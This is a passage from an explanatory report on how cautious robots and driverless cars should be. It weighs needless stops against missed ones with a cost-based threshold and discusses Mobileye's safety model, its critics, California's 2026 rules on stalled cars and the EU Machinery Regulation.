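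Those operators knew the machine, but a hospital visitor would need a simple request, such as to move the chair on the robot's left. When the STRANDS robots asked people nearby to push them clear, only just over half of the attempts succeeded. Helping also takes bystanders' time, and someone who pushes a heavy robot without training could run it over a foot. Remote assistance avoids that risk, but robots can wait a long time when many need help at once, as happened during San Francisco's blackout.

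### Has anyone measured injuries as well as time?

No published study seems to compare ways of avoiding needless stops by both the time they save and the injuries they cause. The experiments above measured task time, distance or collision energy. Waymo publishes injury figures comparing its cars with human drivers, but not comparing different stopping rules.

The experiments were also far too short to measure injuries. Scalera's 27 volunteers spent about two hours in total walking near the arm, and the Neuromeka robot ran for a little over five hours. Even if nobody was hurt in those five hours, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that the robot injures people less than about once every 1.7 hours. To show with the same confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours, its maker would need about 300,000 hours without an injury. A fleet of 100 robots, each working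 3,000 hours a year, could reach that in one year.

In the meantime, researchers could count close calls, in which the robot kept moving although somebody was nearer than the required distance. This happened in Parma and colleagues' test with a real arm. Kim and colleagues could find out how often their network missed a worker by labelling the people in their recordings by hand and replaying the data again. If researchers published these counts with the time saved, a buyer could see whether a faster robot was skipping only needless stops or necessary ones too.

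## How cautious should a robot be, and who decides?

A robot can only estimate the danger when it decides whether to stop, so somebody has to choose how likely an injury must be before it does. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a needless stop and the harm from a missed one.

### A threshold for stopping

Let p be the chance that somebody will be hurt if the robot carries on, H the harm of a missed stop, and c the full cost of a needless stop, including the time of everyone it delays. Carrying on costs pH on average. Stopping costs (1 − p)c, because the stop is needless with probability 1 − p. Stopping is therefore better when

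p > c / (c + H).

Suppose the robot could break somebody's toe, and that treatment, lost work and pain come to $5,000. A MiR250 loses about seven seconds each time it stops from full speed, which costs about $0.05 if its time is worth $25 an hour. The threshold is then about 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the robot is crossing a street, where stopping brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 crash between cars that swerve round it. That stop costs $50, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. (If a stop costs c even when it is needed, the threshold is c/H, which is almost the same.)

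Doctors face a similar choice when they aren't sure that a patient is ill. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, because a doctor can also order a test before deciding on treatment. A robot can likewise slow down and look again. If slowing down costs $0.01 and the second look always shows whether there is a danger, slowing down is better than carrying on when the risk is above 1 in 500,000, and better than a $0.05 stop when the risk is below 80%. If the second look misses one danger in 1,000, the robot should stop without looking again once the risk exceeds about 0.8%.

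The rule also shows why a high ratio of needless to needed stops doesn't prove that a robot is too cautious. The detector in the earlier example made 9,999 needless stops and about 100 needed ones in a million encounters. At $0.05 each, the needless stops cost about $500, while the needed ones prevent about $500,000 of harm. At $50 each, the needless stops cost almost as much as the harm prevented, so the detector is barely worth having.

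Whether a balancing robot can stop safely can change from one moment to the next, so no single threshold for stopping would suit it all the time. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a neural network, trained in simulation, that predicts whether a humanoid's stopping routine would work from its current state. If it wouldn't, the paper suggests that the robot could first recover to a state from which it can stop safely.

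### Objections to the rule

Any robot that moves near people trades some risk of injury, such as a broken toe, against seconds of delay, even though many people would refuse to weigh the two. If a robot stops only when the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, and a stop costs $0.05, its designers have treated the injury as no worse than a loss of about $50, whether or not they wrote that figure down. If they do write it down, other people can at least dispute it.

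This reply doesn't show that $5,000 is the right figure, or that enough short delays could ever outweigh a death. Someone who thinks no number of delays could can set a maximum risk of serious injury first and reduce delays only within that limit, but somebody still has to choose the maximum.

The probabilities are also poorly known, and a few hours of tests can't confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000. Often this uncertainty doesn't matter, because the designer only needs to know which side of the threshold the risk is on. If an alarm means a 1% chance of injury and a stop costs $0.05, the robot should stop even if the estimate is a hundred times too high. Close to the threshold, the designer can use the highest risk that fits the evidence, which causes more stops but gives the company a reason to collect better data. Neither approach helps when the software misses the danger.

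Finally, the rule can't settle questions of fairness. It adds up everybody's gains and losses, but the people who gain time are often not the ones at risk, so it can favour a robot that saves a hospital money by exposing visitors to slightly more danger. Stopping too much can also burden outsiders. Smith argues that emergency crews in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" driverless cars. Including the crews' time in c corrects the total but doesn't compensate them or give them a say.

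### The case for stopping when unsure

Some people think a robot should stop whenever it is unsure, because it can restart after a needless stop but a crushed hand cannot be undone. They see poorly known probabilities as a further reason for caution.

Agility Robotics takes a similar position. It keeps its deployed humanoids behind barriers, and says that companies whose demonstration robots bump into people "have not prioritized their safety architectures". It expects the largest markets to go to companies that gather safety evidence in factories before moving on to shops, hospitals and eventually homes. However, Agility's caution is easier to maintain because its first customers are factories, where barriers are more acceptable than in a hospital corridor.

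The argument from irreversible harm is strong when a stopped robot is harmless, but much weaker when stopping can itself do lasting damage. An earlier version of Agility's own robot fell over when it lost communication, and a stalled Waymo contributed to an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

### Mobileye's requirement that safe cars be useful

The opposing view is that a safety rule must leave the machine able to do its job. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, built this idea into Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set three requirements for the model. It must be sound, meaning that it matches how people understand the legal duty to take reasonable care. It must be useful, because overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks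 traffic. Engineers must also be able to verify that a car follows it.

They give the example of a car that changes lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust, which in most societies would hold up traffic. They also note that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent all of them from hitting it, and could avoid that risk only by "staying in the parking lot". They therefore designed the model to keep the car from causing crashes, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one.

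The simplest part of the model is the gap a car must keep from the car in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a during that time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while braking. If the gap falls below d, the rear car has time ρ to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that follows this rule will never hit the front car, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

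*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) calculates the gap for two cars travelling at 90 km/h with a response time of half a second. The table shows three of its results, with braking in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The last column adds the number of cars one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept that gap.

| Assumption | Gap needed | Cars per hour |
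|---|---|---|
| Front car brakes at up to 1 g, rear car at 0.6 g or more | 40.5 m | About 1,980 |
| No limit on the front car's braking, rear car at 0.6 g or more | 72.4 m | About 1,160 |
| Front car brakes at up to 1 g, rear car is on ice and manages only 0.05 g | 695.3 m | About 130 |

Every row uses the same formula, but the assumed values determine whether the road is usable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if b_max is infinite, a car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow normally. They therefore want regulators to set the values. Usefulness is a requirement of their model, but the model doesn't specify how much risk to accept for it.

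### What the critics found

Koopman and colleagues support the model's general approach, and Intel funded their work and employed Weast, but they found a gap in the original formula. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision during braking if the rear car has the better brakes.

Their main concern is that worst-case assumptions restrict a car too much. If a car treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out, they write, "we'd have gridlock 24 hours a day". They propose dividing driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own provably safe behaviour. A ball rolling into the street, for example, would switch the car to a category with a very low speed. The proof then holds only if the car has chosen the right category, so the uncertainty remains, but the car no longer has to drive as if the worst case applied everywhere.

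*Certified Control* (2021) describes a related problem with the separate safety monitors that can overrule a car's main software. A good monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and protect the car in a wide range of conditions. The paper argues that a conventional monitor can't meet all three requirements. Automatic emergency braking, for example, may brake too late to prevent a collision.

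Other critics question whether mathematics can distinguish assertive driving, which Mobileye's model permits, from aggressive driving, which it forbids. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the difference depends on what a particular society accepts. The paper translates the model's rules into a formal logic of obligations and permissions, partly to expose ambiguities in them.

The model also does little to discourage needless stops. In its single-lane version, the rear car is responsible for leaving enough room. If a driverless car brakes for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the driver behind is to blame.

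Some newer tests can also miss needless stops. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that generates simulated crashes and replays each one with a reference driver in place of the driverless car. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the driverless car counts as at fault. The reference driver brakes gradually, as people do, instead of simply switching between safe and unsafe, and Mobileye's model is used only as an extra check. Because the test starts from a collision, it can't detect a needless stop that didn't cause one.

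Mobileye has since added a statistical requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, say that a driverless car should fail no more often than human drivers and also avoid unreasonable risks. They want companies to be open about where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. That would help outsiders challenge a company's choice, though the company would still make it.

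The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different machines. If a stop costs five cents, a robot following the decision rule should stop even at very small risks. But stopping at every doubt is dangerous as well as inconvenient when a stop can cause a crash.

### Who sets the level in practice?

Standards committees make many of the choices, such as the assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s and the limits on contact force. These numbers imply a trade-off between injuries and delays, but the committees don't usually state it. The firm that installs a robot then does a risk assessment and chooses speeds and protective fields for the building. In the German survey, most integrators said the standards limit what their robots can do.

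Insurers also influence how cautious robots are, and German accident insurers' recommendations contributed to the contact limits. These insurers pay for injuries, but not for the time a porter loses when stuck behind a robot. Courts decide after an injury whether a company took reasonable care. Regulators can require permits, as California does for driverless cars, but a hospital delivery robot generally needs no such permit.

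Most of these bodies deal with injuries far more than with delays. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires driverless car companies to show that they can pay for injury, death or property damage from collisions, but the requirement doesn't mention delays. Courts in many countries rarely compensate strangers for lost time alone. In a statement published by Intel, Mobileye's chief executive Amnon Shashua said of driverless cars that "the ability to assign fault is the key". A needless stop may delay dozens of people by a few seconds each, and none of them has much reason to sue.

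Makers have a reason to build robots that stop too often if they ignore delays to passers-by or fear bad publicity. Suppose a stop costs a robot's owner $0.05 and delays three passers-by for 20 seconds each, which costs them $0.45 in total. If everybody's costs count, the robot should stop to avoid a $5,000 injury when the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000. A maker who ignores the passers-by will set the threshold at 1 in 100,000. If bad publicity raises the maker's own loss from an injury to $50,000, the threshold falls to 1 in a million, a hundredth of the one that counts everybody's costs.

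Commercial pressure can also make robots less cautious. Waymo made its cars more assertive because passive ones disrupted traffic, and a hospital won't keep a robot that never delivers on time. A company that expects to settle injury claims cheaply may also accept too much risk. The bias towards stopping is therefore likely to be strongest where the people delayed aren't customers, such as pedestrians on a pavement or drivers behind a robotaxi.

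### California's rules on stalled cars

California now treats some stalled driverless cars as failures that companies must report. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the rules on 28 April 2026. Before that, the department learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

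The rules define a "vehicle immobilization" as a case where a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue by itself, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stopped, what the company tried first, and whether the car blocked emergency crews or stopped on rail tracks. It must also report whether several of its cars stalled at once.

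This definition leaves out many of the stops that caused trouble in the San Francisco blackout. More than 96% of the long stops that day ended with the car driving on by itself. A car that blocks a lane for 13 minutes while it waits for remote advice, and then drives on, doesn't count as immobilized. Including every stop in a traffic lane that lasts longer than a set time would close this gap, provided companies could leave out ordinary traffic jams.

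Companies must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h), including what kind of object the car's software indicated. These reports could reveal needless braking, but according to the Assembly's paper they are compulsory only for cars with a testing permit. NHTSA, the federal regulator, has already treated such braking as a possible defect. It investigated Cruise after complaints about inappropriate hard braking, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

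The California DMV dropped an older requirement to report every time a test car left autonomous mode. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave little insight into safety. The change was sensible because a company that wanted a good record had a reason to discourage its test drivers from taking over when in doubt.

California's regulations also require a company's plan for system failures to include moving a stalled car away from active lanes "to the extent practicable", according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it.

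Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Inside Global Tech gives the starting date as 1 July 2026, but the Assembly's paper gives 1 January. The notice carries no set penalty, and according to the paper, it is unclear what the DMV will do after receiving one.

The DMV's stronger power lets it restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking traffic and emergency crews in August 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Narrower restrictions are easier to use, and they suit cars that are too cautious as well as cars that are not cautious enough. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways because its cars were entering roadworks, while NHTSA has pressed companies about cars that block emergency crews.

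Penalties for stalling could, however, lead companies to let their cars take more risks. Suppose a needless stop costs a company $5 and a serious injury $1 million, so its cars stop when the risk of injury exceeds 1 in 200,000. A $500 fine for every stop in a traffic lane would raise that threshold to about 1 in 2,000. The company could reduce its fines by programming its cars to pull over, but also by letting them drive on at risks up to a hundred times higher. A regulator that penalizes stalls therefore also has to check whether cars are failing to stop when they should.

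### The EU Machinery Regulation from January 2027

Most provisions of the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will apply from 20 January 2027. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and, as Murphy (2026) notes in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, applies directly in the member states. Machines that reach the EU market before that date must meet the old directive, according to Baker McKenzie (2025).

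The regulation takes more account of autonomous machines and AI. Where relevant, a mobile machine that drives itself must have a supervisory function that lets a person stop or restart it remotely or move it to a safe position. Being able to move it could help when a robot has stalled across a ward door. An outside body will also have to assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. This may delay some software that could reduce needless stops, but such software could also cause a robot to keep moving when it should stop.

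CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) called for delaying the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, when they would start together with those of another EU law. According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives also wanted the AI requirements delayed by at least 24 months.

The EU changed the timetable for AI but kept the Machinery Regulation's starting date. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 will move the main requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to do this. In the meantime, a vision system that detects people must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements. A Northern Ireland Assembly document about the amending law also gives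 the starting date as 20 January 2027. Industry wanted the cybersecurity requirements postponed, but they don't appear to have been.

The regulation covers health and safety, so it doesn't limit needless stops as such. A robot that halts every few minutes can comply as long as its stops don't endanger anyone. If a stopped robot blocks an escape route or traps somebody against a wall, the stop is a hazard that the maker has to address. If the stop only makes nurses wait, the hospital has to deal with that in its contract with the supplier.
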